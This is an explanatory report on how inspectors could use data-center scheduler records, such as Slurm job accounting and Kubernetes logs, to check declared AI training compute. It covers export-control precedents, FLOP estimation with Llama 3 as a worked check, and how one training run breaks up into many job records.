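# Reviewing job scheduler records and workload logs in data-center inspections

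## Why inspectors would read a data center's records

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings that houses thousands of accelerators, along with the network, power supply and cooling they need. Accelerators are chips designed for the arithmetic that AI requires, and are usually graphics processing units (GPUs). They do two broad kinds of AI work. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Inference uses a finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to customers' questions. The same accelerator can do training one day and inference the next.

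People who use such a facility usually submit jobs rather than choose machines by hand. A job is a unit of work that comes with a request for machines and time, such as 512 accelerators for two days. Software called the scheduler assigns the job to machines, starts it, and stores a job record with its owner, machines, times and outcome. Over months, these records build up into a history of the facility's work. The operator, which runs the data center and its management software, holds this history. Some of the work may belong to tenants, customers who rent part of the facility and run their own work there.

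Inspectors would want records of past workloads because a visit shows them only the facility's current state. An inspector who arrives in April can count accelerators, note serial numbers and watch the machines run, but can't learn from this what the machines computed in January.

### The test rule

Suppose states agree on a single rule, that operators must declare every training run above a set size. In a declaration, an operator tells inspectors what its accelerators did or will do. A run's size is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations (such as additions or multiplications) it performs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful AI systems of that year at approximately 10^25 FLOP.

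The rule does not forbid training or address whether a model is safe. An operator could still break it in at least two ways, by leaving a large run out of the declaration or by declaring the accelerator time under a false label, such as inference for customers. Inspectors could not detect either violation by counting chips, because a facility with enough chips to break the rule could also use them for permitted work.

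A data center's electricity use gives a rough check on its work from outside the site. Wasil and colleagues think analysts could use it to make a reasonable estimate of the operations performed. They also warn that such measurements may detect only large violations, and that detecting smaller ones or particular unauthorized runs may require more precise monitoring. Scheduler records and workload logs break the work down by job, which a site-wide energy total does not, but the party under inspection wrote them.

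### What the proposals ask inspectors to read

Wasil and colleagues compare ten verification methods, including inspection of declared data centers. Much of the inspectors' work would be checking hardware: cataloguing chip identifiers, confirming that the site's total computing power stays under an agreed limit, and looking for tampering. States could also require chips to keep activity logs. Inspectors would analyze these logs to confirm that operators use the chips for declared purposes and within agreed limits, and that the chips run only licensed code. They would also examine the records and transcripts of large-scale training runs.

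Scheduler records would most naturally count as evidence of training runs, and they already exist because operators need them to run their sites. States would mostly still have to require manufacturers to provide chip activity logs, which the chip itself would keep, using a feature it came with or one added by retrofit. Wasil and colleagues note that inspections could probably detect unauthorized training only if hardware rules of this kind were in place, which is a considerable condition. They also name doctored logs, along with concealed hardware, as ways for an operator to evade data center inspections.

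The value of records also depends on how often inspectors come. Wasil and colleagues describe periodic visits, a permanent presence at certain sites, and short-notice challenge inspections prompted by suspicion. Inspectors stationed at a site can observe some of the work directly, while those who visit periodically depend on records for everything that happened between visits.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, and it divides verification into checking declared uses and ruling out undeclared ones. To check declared uses, a verifier has to establish that models and their outputs were produced as the operator claims, and that the models, data and code have any properties the rules require. To rule out undeclared uses, the verifier has to account for the use of known data centers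 and show that nobody has hidden data centers, or large scattered collections of chips, available for violations.

They then set out six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the job alone:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors for quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

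Logs are part of the on-chip layer, in which chips would record traces of their own activity for confidential analysis. Baker and colleagues say this layer offers the greatest transparency into what chips do. They also say it has unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including suppliers that one side does not trust, and they warn that states might have to replace insecure chips.

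In this scheme, the operator's ordinary job records fall outside the six layers and are closer to the declaration, as part of the account that inspectors test against evidence the operator does not control. That seems the right starting point, because an operator intent on hiding a run would have both the motive and the ability to edit the scheduler's database.

No international agreement now in force appears to give inspectors the right to read such records. Both papers discuss agreements that states might make in future, and Baker and colleagues add that it will probably remain possible to circumvent the on-chip and off-chip layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. The existing rules are national laws, mainly American export controls.

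### Three questions about a record

Suppose an inspector receives a job record showing that a tenant used 4,000 accelerators for three weeks to serve a chatbot. The record raises three separate questions.

One question for inspectors is whether the work took place as recorded. A job recorded as something else may have been training, even if it ran on the listed machines for the listed weeks. Or the machines may have been idle, and the operator may have invented the entry to fill a gap. One proposed test is re-execution, in which inspectors run a sampled part of the recorded job again and compare the results.

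Inspectors also need to know whether the records cover all the work that took place. They can't establish this by checking only the entries they are given. If an operator hands over 50,000 accurate job records and withholds one, every record that an inspector samples will pass. To test completeness, inspectors need a known total from outside the file that the entries should add up to. In this approach, called compute accounting, inspectors show that verified work uses so much of the facility's capacity that too little is left for a violation.

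When a rule sets its limit in FLOP, inspectors also need to work out how many FLOP the recorded work used. A job record lists machines and times, but it does not normally give the number of operations, which depends on how heavily the accelerators were used during those hours. A run can also be spread over many small jobs, so inspectors may have to decide which records belong together before they can add anything up.

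Genuineness and completeness correspond fairly closely to two tasks that Baker and colleagues distinguish: checking that declared work happened as claimed, and accounting for the use of known data centers. Records at a declared site can't address their remaining concern, hidden data centers, because an operator could hand over perfect records for that site while running another in secret.

Reading records can also harm the operator by exposing trade secrets and customers' business. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest limiting access so that inspectors can establish that no unauthorized training run is under way but cannot see exactly what tasks the machines perform.

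### The US safeguard plans for supercomputers

Record review is routine in some inspection regimes. Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons review a facility's records after touring and physically inspecting it. The closest precedent for computers comes from US export controls. The United States licensed the sale of high-performance computers to certain countries on condition that the buyer keep usage logs and open them to inspection.

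The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses these exports, set out the conditions in a model document, *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)*. In it, an imaginary company wants a 16-processor server for underwater weather forecasting. The company certifies that it will use the machine only for activities that BIS has approved. It promises not to use it for work on nuclear explosives, missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, or chemical or biological weapons. It may not re-export the computer or upgrade its performance without permission.

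Most of the remaining conditions govern how the machine is used. It has to run software that restricts access to authorized people, limits usage and produces logs. The buyer's own security personnel have to monitor the system around the clock and supervise new accounts and passwords. They also have to inspect programs where necessary, remove any that break the license, inspect the usage logs "to the extent necessary" and keep records of them for at least two years.

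The US government oversaw this self-policing. The buyer agreed to a physical inspection on short notice, with access to all data about computational use. Officials could analyze any program that had run on the machine, compare current and archived usage logs with the uses the license allowed, and check whether each user was acceptable. The plan barred remote users from running programs on the machine without BIS's permission, and BIS could ask for a signed addendum from each site whose users had full remote computational access.

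Whether a sale needed a safeguard plan generally depended on the destination and the computer's performance. BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* called for a plan with every license application for countries it called Tier III, a group of military or proliferation concern. Most commercial buyers needed to provide only their own certification, but US agencies could add conditions when the type of buyer or the computer's power posed a greater risk.

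These documents establish what the government could inspect, but not whether officials ever opened a log. The best evidence of how site visits went in practice is older than the archived BIS pages. It comes from GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a report to Congress by its auditor, then called the General Accounting Office. In late 1997 Congress had ordered the Commerce Department to visit every computer above a set performance level that exporters shipped to the countries of concern, with or without a license. Exporters shipped 390 such computers in the first year, and the department had completed checks on 104 of them, about 27 percent.

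China accounts for most of the shortfall. American officials had verified only one of the 191 machines there. Citing sovereignty, Chinese authorities refused visits to the 105 that had arrived before a bilateral arrangement of June 1998. Another 82 arrived later but lacked the Chinese end-user certificate that the arrangement relied on. Requests for the remaining three were pending. American law required inspections throughout, but the requirement was of little use without the consent of the country where the computers stood.

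According to GAO, the completed visits confirmed where a computer was, but confirmed whether its owner used it as intended only "to the extent practical". Officials had instructions to note the serial number and any upgrade, to ask who had remote access and why, and to look for signs of military ownership or weapons work, such as security too tight for a commercial site. The guidelines that GAO lists do not mention usage logs. All 104 results were favorable, meaning that an official had seen the machine and found nothing inconsistent with the license or the license exception. In a separate case, still open at the time, the department found that two computers had possibly gone to a military user.

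These figures show how little a site visit establishes about a computer's use when the visitor mainly looks at the hardware. A computer can be in the right room, with the right serial number, and have spent the previous month on forbidden calculations. The figures are not a test of log inspection, because the visits included machines that exporters had shipped without a license, and which were therefore not covered by the safeguard plans that licenses required.

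The plan is still required. BIS moved the requirement to a supplement on license applications in April 2006. BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, last updated in October 2024, keeps it for high-performance computers bound for Tier 3 countries or for Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, a third-party copy checked on August 26, 2026, has the same paragraph. The paragraph requires only a signed plan, and the terms about logs are in the sample it refers to.

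A newer part of the same regulations applies the idea to AI. BIS's *Part 748*, as of May 2026, lets approved data centers abroad receive controlled chips under a standing authorization. Their operators must "generate logs and other records of usage", a phrase also found in the supercomputer plans. They must keep compliance records for five years, produce them at BIS's request and cooperate with audits of records and facilities. They also need permission to train certain advanced AI models outside a list of favored countries. On paper, this is close to the test rule because the same document limits training and requires usage logs. However, it is a condition that one government places on its exports, and the text does not show that BIS has enforced it or audited anyone under it.

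Under the supercomputer plans, a license forbade certain kinds of work, so a single log entry for a weapons program would have shown a violation. The test rule forbids only undeclared training above a certain quantity, so inspectors have to know how large that quantity is compared with the rest of a facility's work.

### An illustrative facility

In a hypothetical inspection, inspectors review a 90-day quarter at a facility with 100,000 Nvidia H100-class accelerators. The facility can supply 100,000 × 24 × 90 = 216 million accelerator-hours in that quarter. An accelerator-hour is one accelerator allocated for one hour, whether or not it computes at full speed.

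The next step is to turn hours into FLOP. Take a peak rate of 989 teraFLOP/s for each accelerator, or 989 trillion operations per second. Real workloads fall well short of the peak, and the share they achieve is called utilization. At an assumed utilization of 40%, one accelerator-hour yields

989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 3,600 ≈ 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP.

Dividing the size of a training run by this figure gives the accelerator-hours it needs.

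| Training run | Accelerator-hours | Share of the quarter | Time on the whole facility | Accelerators if spread over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | about 70 million | 32% | about 29 days | about 32,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 7 million | 3.2% | about 3 days | about 3,200 |

All of these numbers are illustrative. They describe no real site, and a facility with newer chips or a different utilization would give others.

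The choice of threshold changes the inspectors' task considerably. Suppose they can account for 95% of the accelerator-hours. The remaining 5% is 10.8 million accelerator-hours. At the assumed utilization, that is far too little for a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, but enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP with more than 3 million accelerator-hours left over.

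## What cluster software records about each job

Inspectors trying to account for 95% of a facility's accelerator-hours would probably start by adding up job records. How much they can account for this way depends on what the scheduler stores by default and what the operator has to switch on. The clearest public documentation covers Slurm, an open-source scheduler maintained by SchedMD and used by Meta on two large AI research clusters. One record in this section is invented, but the software and clusters are real. Their designers had billing, planning and repairs in mind rather than inspection.

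### A job's path through Slurm

A Slurm user can submit a script to run when machines become free, ask for an interactive session, or launch a program directly. According to SchedMD's *Job Launch Design Guide*, the request then goes to the controller, the central program that manages the cluster, along with the user's numeric ID. The site's plug-ins may change the request. The controller then checks that the user is allowed to request these resources, picks machines taking the network layout into account, and returns a job number. If no machines are free, the job waits in a queue or, where the site allows it, the controller stops lower-priority jobs to make room.

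A program on each assigned machine then starts the user's code. The controller takes no direct part in this launch, and it logs when the code finishes. It can therefore record who held which machines and for how long, but it does not observe the computation.

Most sites that want a lasting history send job records to SlurmDBD, a separate accounting program that writes them to a database. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* explains that one such database can hold the records of several clusters. If SlurmDBD stops responding, the controller queues new records and sends them later. It starts dropping records if the queue exceeds its maximum size, so a long outage can leave gaps in even an honest operator's database.

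Slurm does not require sites to keep these records. If a site leaves out the accounting settings, Slurm records no accounting information. A site can also use the "nojobs" setting to enforce limits on users without storing job entries.

SchedMD's *slurm.conf*, the manual for Slurm's main configuration file, includes processors, memory, machines and energy among the resources that Slurm tracks automatically, but not GPUs, which an administrator has to add by name. Without that setting, inspectors would have to work out accelerator counts from the list of machines. That is easy if every machine has eight accelerators and serves one job at a time, but much harder if jobs share machines. Although energy is on the default list, Slurm collects no energy readings until the administrator chooses a source for them.

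### Reading one record

Slurm's sacct command prints job records. SchedMD's *sacct*, the command's manual, lists more than 100 fields, though an inspector would mostly need about a dozen. The following invented record, with simplified resource fields, describes a job on 512 machines (Slurm calls them nodes) with eight accelerators each.

| Field | Invented entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| JobID | 4810233 | Number the controller gave the job |
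| User | mlee | Person who ran it |
| Account | lm-research | Account it ran under |
| JobName | run_a | Name of the job |
| ReqTRES | gres/gpu=4096, node=512 | Resources requested |
| AllocTRES | gres/gpu=4096, node=512 | Resources allocated |
| NodeList | h[0001-0512] | Machines used |
| Submit | 2026-07-06 09:30 | Time of the request |
| Start | 2026-07-06 12:00 | Time the job began |
| End | 2026-07-11 18:00 | Time it stopped |
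| State | NODE_FAIL | It stopped because a machine failed |
| SubmitLine | sbatch --nodes=512 --gres=gpu:8 run_a.sh | Full command that submitted it |

The job held its 4,096 accelerators for 126 hours, or 516,096 accelerator-hours. That is about 7% of what a 10^25 FLOP run would need at the illustrative facility. The record does not show whether run_a trained a model.

Suppose the site automatically requeues failed jobs and this job starts again on July 12. It keeps its job number, but Slurm stores a second record for the new run and resets the submission time. By default, sacct prints only the most recent record for that number. An inspector who relied on the default would miss more than half a million accelerator-hours, even if the site had hidden nothing. A sacct option displays every record for a job, and newer versions of Slurm also give each run its own identifier.

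By default, sacct also covers only the period since midnight on the current cluster, and it shows ordinary users only their own jobs. Inspectors would therefore want to specify the query themselves and include all users, all clusters, the full period and all duplicate records.

Besides the main job record, Slurm keeps entries for the job's steps, the separate pieces of work launched inside it. One step covers the submitted script, and Slurm adds another each time the script uses Slurm's own launch command. Steps can show that a single allocation contained several programs, but a site can limit how many steps it stores per job.

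Unintentional errors also get into the records. Sometimes the database still lists a job as running after the controller has lost track of it. SchedMD calls these runaway jobs and provides a command that repairs their records by setting the end time to the latest of a few earlier times, including the start. If the start is the latest, the repaired record shows a duration of zero, even if the job ran for days. The administrative tool that includes this command can also change some other fields, such as comments and tracked resources, so inspectors may not be reading the original entry.

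### How long Slurm keeps its records

Slurm never deletes job records unless an administrator sets a time limit, which can be a number of hours, days or months after the job ends. SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*, the manual for the accounting program's settings, calls this deletion purging. Archiving, which copies the records to files before they leave the database, is a separate setting and is off by default. An administrator who sets a purge time and does nothing else will lose the individual records permanently.

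Slurm has a separate time limit for keeping usage summaries, so inspectors might still find an account's total usage for a given month after the records of individual jobs are gone. These totals would help them check the facility's overall work but not answer questions about a particular job.

In *SlurmDB Archive settings* (Edmon 2022), a Harvard administrator posted a configuration that archives jobs, steps and usage summaries and purges them from the live database after six months. He wrote that Slurm's archive function had worked well there for six years. One site can't establish what is typical, but under settings like these, an inspector who came once a year would need the archive for about half of the period under review. To meet the five-year American rule for approved data centers abroad, a site would have to keep its archive much longer.

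Submitted scripts may be deleted sooner than the job records. Slurm stores a job's script and its environment variables (settings passed to the program) only if the administrator turns this on. In the support ticket *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the database job_script_table* (2025), SchedMD's Stephen Kendall warned that the table of scripts was likely to become particularly large and that a site might want to purge it sooner. At the time, this meant purging the job records as well. A Slurm user's mailing-list message, *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*, reports that version 26.05 added separate limits for scripts and environments, and ManKier's copy of the newer manual, *slurmdbd.conf*, lists them. An operator can now keep job records for years while deleting the scripts after a few weeks, simply to save space.

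### Kubernetes and in-house schedulers

Kubernetes is the other widely used system for running work on clusters. It runs programs in containers, which package a program with the files it needs, and groups containers into pods. Every request to start, change or delete a pod goes through a central program called the API server. The server can keep an audit log of who made each request, when, and what it affected, but only if the administrator has supplied a policy for what to log. The site also decides how long to keep the log.

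Kubernetes separately produces events, which are short notices of things such as the assignment of a pod to a machine or the failure of a container. By default, the API server keeps them for one hour. Inspectors who arrive weeks later would find them only if the operator had copied them elsewhere.

Sites that train models on Kubernetes often add queueing software such as Kueue or Volcano, which holds a job back until there is room for it. It keeps an entry with the job's request and status, which is closer to a Slurm record. But the entry is part of the cluster's current state and generally disappears when someone deletes the job. Long-term history on Kubernetes therefore depends on what the operator exports, whereas a Slurm database keeps all its records unless someone sets a retention limit.

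Companies that write their own schedulers have published little about what those systems store. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu et al., 2024) gives a partial view. It covers Acme, a Shanghai AI Laboratory data center where the scheduler is built on Slurm in one cluster and on Kubernetes in the other. The researchers took job logs from the scheduler's database, which included submission, start and end times, final status, requested resources and the working directory. So an operator can keep Slurm-like records on Kubernetes if it builds a database for them.

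### Records made beside the scheduler

Other software records each job as it runs, usually in more detail. Hu and colleagues combined the job logs with hardware readings taken every 15 seconds, including processor, memory and network use, GPU measurements and power. They also collected the text that training programs printed.

Meta keeps a health record for each machine. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta checks each machine every five minutes for GPU errors, broken links and missing storage. If a check finds a serious failure, the scheduler removes the machine and restarts its jobs elsewhere. An inspector could therefore expect a record like the invented one above to have a matching entry in the failed machine's health log.

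| Record | Who or what writes it | Detail | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node logs and health checks | Operating system and operator's monitoring software | Errors, failed parts, service status | Set by the operator; often days or weeks in fast storage, longer if archived |
| Accelerator telemetry | Monitoring software reading the chips | Activity, memory and power every few seconds | One to two weeks in fast storage, months to years in long-term storage, in NVIDIA's design |
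| Training-framework logs | The training program | Steps completed, errors, restarts, often the training loss | Set by the team that runs the job |
| Checkpoints | The training program | Model weights and training state | Set by the team; older copies are costly to keep |
| Experiment trackers | A logging service that the training program contacts | Settings and results, compared across runs | Set by the team or the service |

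The telemetry figures come from NVIDIA's *Telemetry and Observability*, a reference design that operators may or may not follow. In that design, a program on every machine collects data and forwards it to a central gateway, which can filter and sample the data before storing it, so the long-term store may hold less than the machines produced. Operators have good reason to reduce the volume, because one reading every 15 seconds from each of 100,000 accelerators comes to about 52 billion readings per quarter for a single measurement such as power.

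Training logs are particularly useful for linking jobs. In Acme's logs for two large models, Hu and colleagues found each submission's start and end times and its first and last training steps. A reader can use the step numbers, which the scheduler's records lack, to tell whether a job continued from where the previous one stopped or went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated some work.

Checkpoints are even stronger evidence because they contain the model, but they take up a lot of storage. Hu and colleagues report that a common training method needs 2 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights and 12 for the optimizer, which holds the information used to update them. A checkpoint with both would take about 1.7 terabytes for their model with 123 billion parameters, so a team that saves one every hour has an ordinary reason to delete most of them.

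### What honest records look like

Inspectors can get some idea of what to expect from published traces, which are collections of job records that operators release for research. The Acme trace covers Seren and Kalos, two clusters used to develop language models, from March to August 2023. Meta's trace covers 11 months on RSC-1, a general AI research cluster, and RSC-2, a smaller cluster for computer vision. All four clusters used Nvidia A100 accelerators, which are a generation older than those in the illustrative facility.

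| Cluster | Accelerators | Accelerator jobs | Share of accelerator time taken by large work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalos | 2,416 | about 20,000 in six months | over 96% for jobs on 256 or more accelerators |
| Seren | 2,288 | about 664,000 in six months | 69.5% for pretraining jobs |
| RSC-1 | about 16,000 | about 7,200 per day | over 66% for jobs on 256 or more accelerators |
| RSC-2 | about 8,000 | about 4,400 per day | 52% for jobs on 256 or more accelerators |

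In both Acme clusters, the median job lasted two minutes, and fewer than 7% of jobs asked for more than eight accelerators. In Kalos, evaluation, which tests a model on sets of questions or tasks, made up 92.9% of jobs but took only 0.8% of the recorded accelerator time. Pretraining, the long initial stage of training a language model, made up 3.2% of jobs and took 94.0% of the time. If the labels were right, an inspector could have covered that 94.0% by reading only the pretraining records, roughly 640 out of 20,000.

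The same approach would work less well at Meta. Jobs that each ran on about 4,000 accelerators made up less than 1% of jobs and used 12% of the clusters' resources, so much of the time went to medium-sized jobs. Kokolis and colleagues stress that their clusters serve many kinds of research and are more varied than clusters devoted to language models.

The number of records is just as hard to predict. If the illustrative facility had as many jobs per accelerator as Kalos, it would produce around 400,000 records in a quarter. It would produce about 4 million at RSC-1's rate and more than 14 million at Seren's. These are straight-line extrapolations from much smaller clusters, but they suggest that the count alone is weak evidence of whether a file is complete.

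Failed jobs are common in these records. In Acme, about 40% of jobs failed, and completed jobs used only 20 to 30% of the accelerator resources. Failed and cancelled jobs used the rest, so inspectors who counted only completed jobs would miss most of the accelerator time. Infrastructure problems, such as broken links between GPUs, caused 11% of the failures that Hu and colleagues analyzed but accounted for over 82% of the accelerator time used by failed jobs. Many of the other failures came from programming mistakes, such as a missing file, that stopped a job within minutes.

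Because jobs fail or reach time limits, a long training run will probably appear in the records as a chain of shorter jobs. Fewer than 5% of jobs lasted more than a day in either Acme cluster. Meta's clusters stop any job after seven days, and may interrupt one after two hours for higher-priority work. Under a seven-day limit, a run of 10^26 FLOP that took the entire illustrative facility for 29 days would need at least five consecutive jobs. The same run spread over 90 days would need at least 13. The absence of month-long jobs from a quarter's records is therefore no evidence against a month-long run.

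Honest records also contain idle time, but the published figures measure different things. Meta's clusters averaged 83% and 85% utilization, apparently meaning the share of the cluster in use rather than the share of peak arithmetic speed. In Acme, around 30% of GPUs were idle at any moment and still drew about 60 watts each. But the median GPU in each Acme cluster was busy at least 97% of the time by the usual monitoring measure, which counts a chip as busy when it is doing any work. A finer measure, the activity of the processing units inside the chip, had a median of about 40%.

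An allocated accelerator may also be idle for part of a job. Hu and colleagues profiled an evaluation of a model's programming ability. Loading the model and preparing data took 29.5% of the job's time, and testing the programs the model wrote took another 19%. The GPU ran inference in the remaining half.

Older traces differ considerably from Acme's, so inspectors should be careful about using them as a baseline. Hu and colleagues compare Acme with Microsoft's Philly trace from 2017 and two traces from 2020, SenseTime's Helios and Alibaba's PAI. The average job used 1.9 accelerators in Philly, 3.7 in Helios and 0.7 in PAI, where jobs could share a chip, compared with 26.8 in Acme's Kalos cluster. Single-accelerator jobs accounted for over 68% of accelerator time in PAI and under 2% in the Acme clusters. The older data centers ran many kinds of machine learning, and most of the difference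 probably comes from the move to large language models.

Acme and Meta's clusters are also imperfect baselines. Acme's trace contains no jobs that served models to users, and Meta's clusters were for research. A commercial facility that combines training with customer inference could have a very different distribution of jobs even if no one had falsified its records.

### What a job record leaves out

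A job record contains very little about the program itself. The command in the invented record includes the filename run_a.sh but not the file's contents. If the site stores scripts, inspectors can read the script, but a script often just starts another program in a directory that the user may since have changed. Even Hu and colleagues, who worked with their own data center's records, had to classify jobs using metadata such as job names and the division that ran them, and some jobs remained unclassified. Unlike Hu and colleagues, inspectors would have particular reason to suspect that the names are misleading.

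An allocation can also contain more than one kind of work. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *slurm user manual* describes interactive jobs, in which Slurm gives the user a command prompt for launching programs. A user could hold 4,096 accelerators for a week, train a model for six days and test it on the seventh. The main job record would show only the user, the machines and the week they were held. Slurm adds step records for programs started with its own launch command, but a program started in another way may have no step record of its own. Separating the kinds of work is harder when a tenant rents machines for months and runs its own scheduler on them, because the tenant then holds the detailed records.

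Work can bypass the scheduler. An administrator with direct access to a machine can start a program on it without submitting a job, unless the site has blocked this. An operator can also remove machines from the scheduler's control, for repairs or another purpose, and use them separately. Slurm's job table would contain no entry for work run in either of these ways.

A facility may have several schedulers, and a complete file from one covers only part of the site. The Acme trace includes every job in Seren and Kalos, but the data center also has clusters for autonomous driving and scientific research. The laboratory serves its finished language models from another separate cluster. Inspectors with the complete Seren and Kalos databases would still need a list of every accelerator at the site and the system that controlled it to know what was missing.

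## Estimating past training from job records

Inspectors cannot calculate total FLOP from job records alone, even if the records are complete. They need the accelerators' peak rate and the share of it that each job achieved, neither of which the scheduler normally stores. They also have to decide which records belong to the same training run, and whether the work was training at all.

### The formula

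The European Commission (2025) gives the usual calculation in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which help companies work out whether the EU's AI Act applies to their models:

C = N × L × H × U

The total FLOP of a training run (C) is the number of accelerators (N) multiplied by the time in seconds (L), the peak rate of each accelerator (H) and the utilization (U). If the number of accelerators changes during a run, the company applies the formula to each period separately and adds up the results. An inspector could do the same with job records.

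A job record supplies N and L. The invented job in the previous section, run_a, held 4,096 accelerators for 126 hours, or 453,600 seconds. With the illustrative facility's peak rate and its assumed utilization of 40%, the estimate is

4,096 × 453,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

Utilization is the weakest part of this estimate. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, puts it between 20% and 60% for most language model training. Chips lose time waiting for data to move through memory and for calculations that have to happen in order. Across that range, run_a could have used between 3.7 × 10^23 and 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. When the Commission estimated the compute of two small models from their published accelerator-hours, it did not know their utilization either and assumed 50%.

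Inspectors could use the training log to narrow the range. If they know the FLOP per training example, the number of examples per step and the time per step, they can calculate the rate the chips achieved and divide it by the peak rate. NVIDIA gives this formula in its benchmarking instructions for Llama 3.1 405B. But the operator supplies both the log and the job record. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes secure hardware that would count a training run's FLOP in a way outsiders could verify.

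The peak rate is also uncertain because it depends on numeric precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. NVIDIA lists 989 teraFLOP/s for an H100 in a common 16-bit format and 1,979 in an 8-bit format, and a job record does not normally show which format the program used. The Commission's guidelines count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so an accelerator-hour can yield up to twice as many FLOP in the 8-bit format. The gain may be smaller in practice, since a program using 8-bit numbers may achieve a lower share of the higher peak.

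Under these ranges, a training run on H100s stays below a limit of 10^25 FLOP if it uses fewer than about 2.3 million accelerator-hours, even at 60% utilization in the 8-bit format, and exceeds the limit if it uses more than about 14 million, even at 20% utilization in the 16-bit format. A run between those sizes, which would take roughly 1% to 6.5% of the illustrative facility's accelerator-hours for the quarter, could be above or below the limit. The Commission asks companies for estimates accurate to within 30%, and inspectors couldn't achieve that accuracy from job records alone.

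### Checking the estimate against Llama 3

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model released in July 2024, is a useful test because Meta published both the accelerator time and the total FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that pretraining used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on up to 16,384 H100s, with utilization between 38% and 43% depending on the stage. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*, which reproduces Meta's model card, gives the training time as 30.84 million accelerator-hours. That would be about 14% of the illustrative facility's accelerator-hours for the quarter.

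| Inputs, all at 40% utilization | Estimate in FLOP | Compared with Meta's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 30.84 million accelerator-hours | 4.4 × 10^25 | 16% higher |
| The same hours, less 10% for lost time | 4.0 × 10^25 | 4% higher |
| 16,384 accelerators for 54 days | 3.0 × 10^25 | 20% lower |
| 39.3 million accelerator-hours | 5.6 × 10^25 | 47% higher |

The last two rows show how easily an inspector could use the wrong hours. Meta's team reported on only 54 days of the run. At 16,384 accelerators, 30.84 million hours would take about 78 days, and the run would have taken longer because some of the training used only 8,192. The 39.3 million figure is the total for three Llama 3.1 models of different sizes.

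The 16% gap in the first row probably has several causes, one of which is that the two figures measure different things. Meta's total matches a common shortcut that needs no hardware data, 6 × parameters × tokens (the pieces of text the model trains on). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The shortcut leaves out some of the work of relating tokens to each other. Erben and colleagues report a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

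Lost time may explain some of the rest. Meta's team lost less than 10% of the elapsed time to interruptions and other delays. If the accelerator-hours include that time, multiplying them by a utilization figure measured while training was running smoothly will overstate the total computation. But Erben and colleagues also cite an estimate that failures reduced utilization by only about 1%. The hours may also include later training stages, since the model card doesn't break them down.

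Meta's total implies an average utilization of about 35% over all 30.84 million hours. An inspector working from job records would need this average, because a record counts every hour that a job held its machines. The estimate was fairly accurate, but it relied on a published utilization figure. An inspector with only the hours and the 20–60% utilization range would get a total between 2.2 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or up to 1.3 × 10^26 without knowing the precision either.

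Inspectors can also check the two methods against each other. Erben and colleagues find that the estimates usually agree within a factor of two, and suggest that regulators treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a company has broken the reporting rules. This test would catch a crude lie, but it would miss an operator who understated the hours and the number of tokens consistently.

### How one run becomes hundreds of records

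Over the 54 days, the Llama 3 run stopped 466 times, or about once every 2.8 hours. Maintenance and changes by the operator caused 47 of the interruptions. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta's team traced about 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Runs like this stop often because their accelerators work in step, and a single failed GPU may force the whole job to restart.

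If the scheduler had created a new record after each interruption, the 54 days would have produced 467 records. Each would cover about 45,000 accelerator-hours on average, or roughly 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than 1% of a 10^25 FLOP limit. An inspector who checked each record separately against the limit would find nothing wrong. The real number may have been lower, because Meta used its own scheduler and automated nearly all of the restarts, some of which may not have needed a new job.

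The records of larger runs would be split up even more. Kokolis and colleagues project a failure every 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 accelerators and about every 14 minutes for one on 131,072. Failures can also split up the records of unrelated jobs. On Meta's research clusters, one job on 1,024 accelerators failed and was requeued 35 times. It could displace lower-priority jobs each time it restarted, and it interrupted other jobs 548 times in total.

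Other problems slow a run without stopping it, so they don't appear in the job records. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on keeping training running through failures, cites earlier work in which competing tasks and network faults slowed language model training by about 35% on average. The record of a slowed job would still show the full number of accelerators and hours, so an inspector who assumed normal utilization would overestimate its FLOP.

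### Joining the records

To find the size of a training run, inspectors would have to identify all the jobs that made it up. They could start with the largest jobs and look for others that ran just before or after them with the same owner, container image (the packaged software that a job runs) and storage path. Some of this information is in submitted scripts or storage logs rather than the basic job record.

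The best link is checkpoint lineage, which means that each job loaded a checkpoint saved by the one before. The step numbers in training logs can confirm it. In an invented example, suppose the logs link run_a to two later records:

| Record | Accelerators | Hours | Accelerator-hours | FLOP at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| run_a, first attempt | 4,096 | 126 | 516,096 | 0.7 × 10^24 |
| run_a, after requeue | 4,096 | 200 | 819,200 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
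| run_b, from run_a's last checkpoint | 8,192 | 300 | 2,457,600 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
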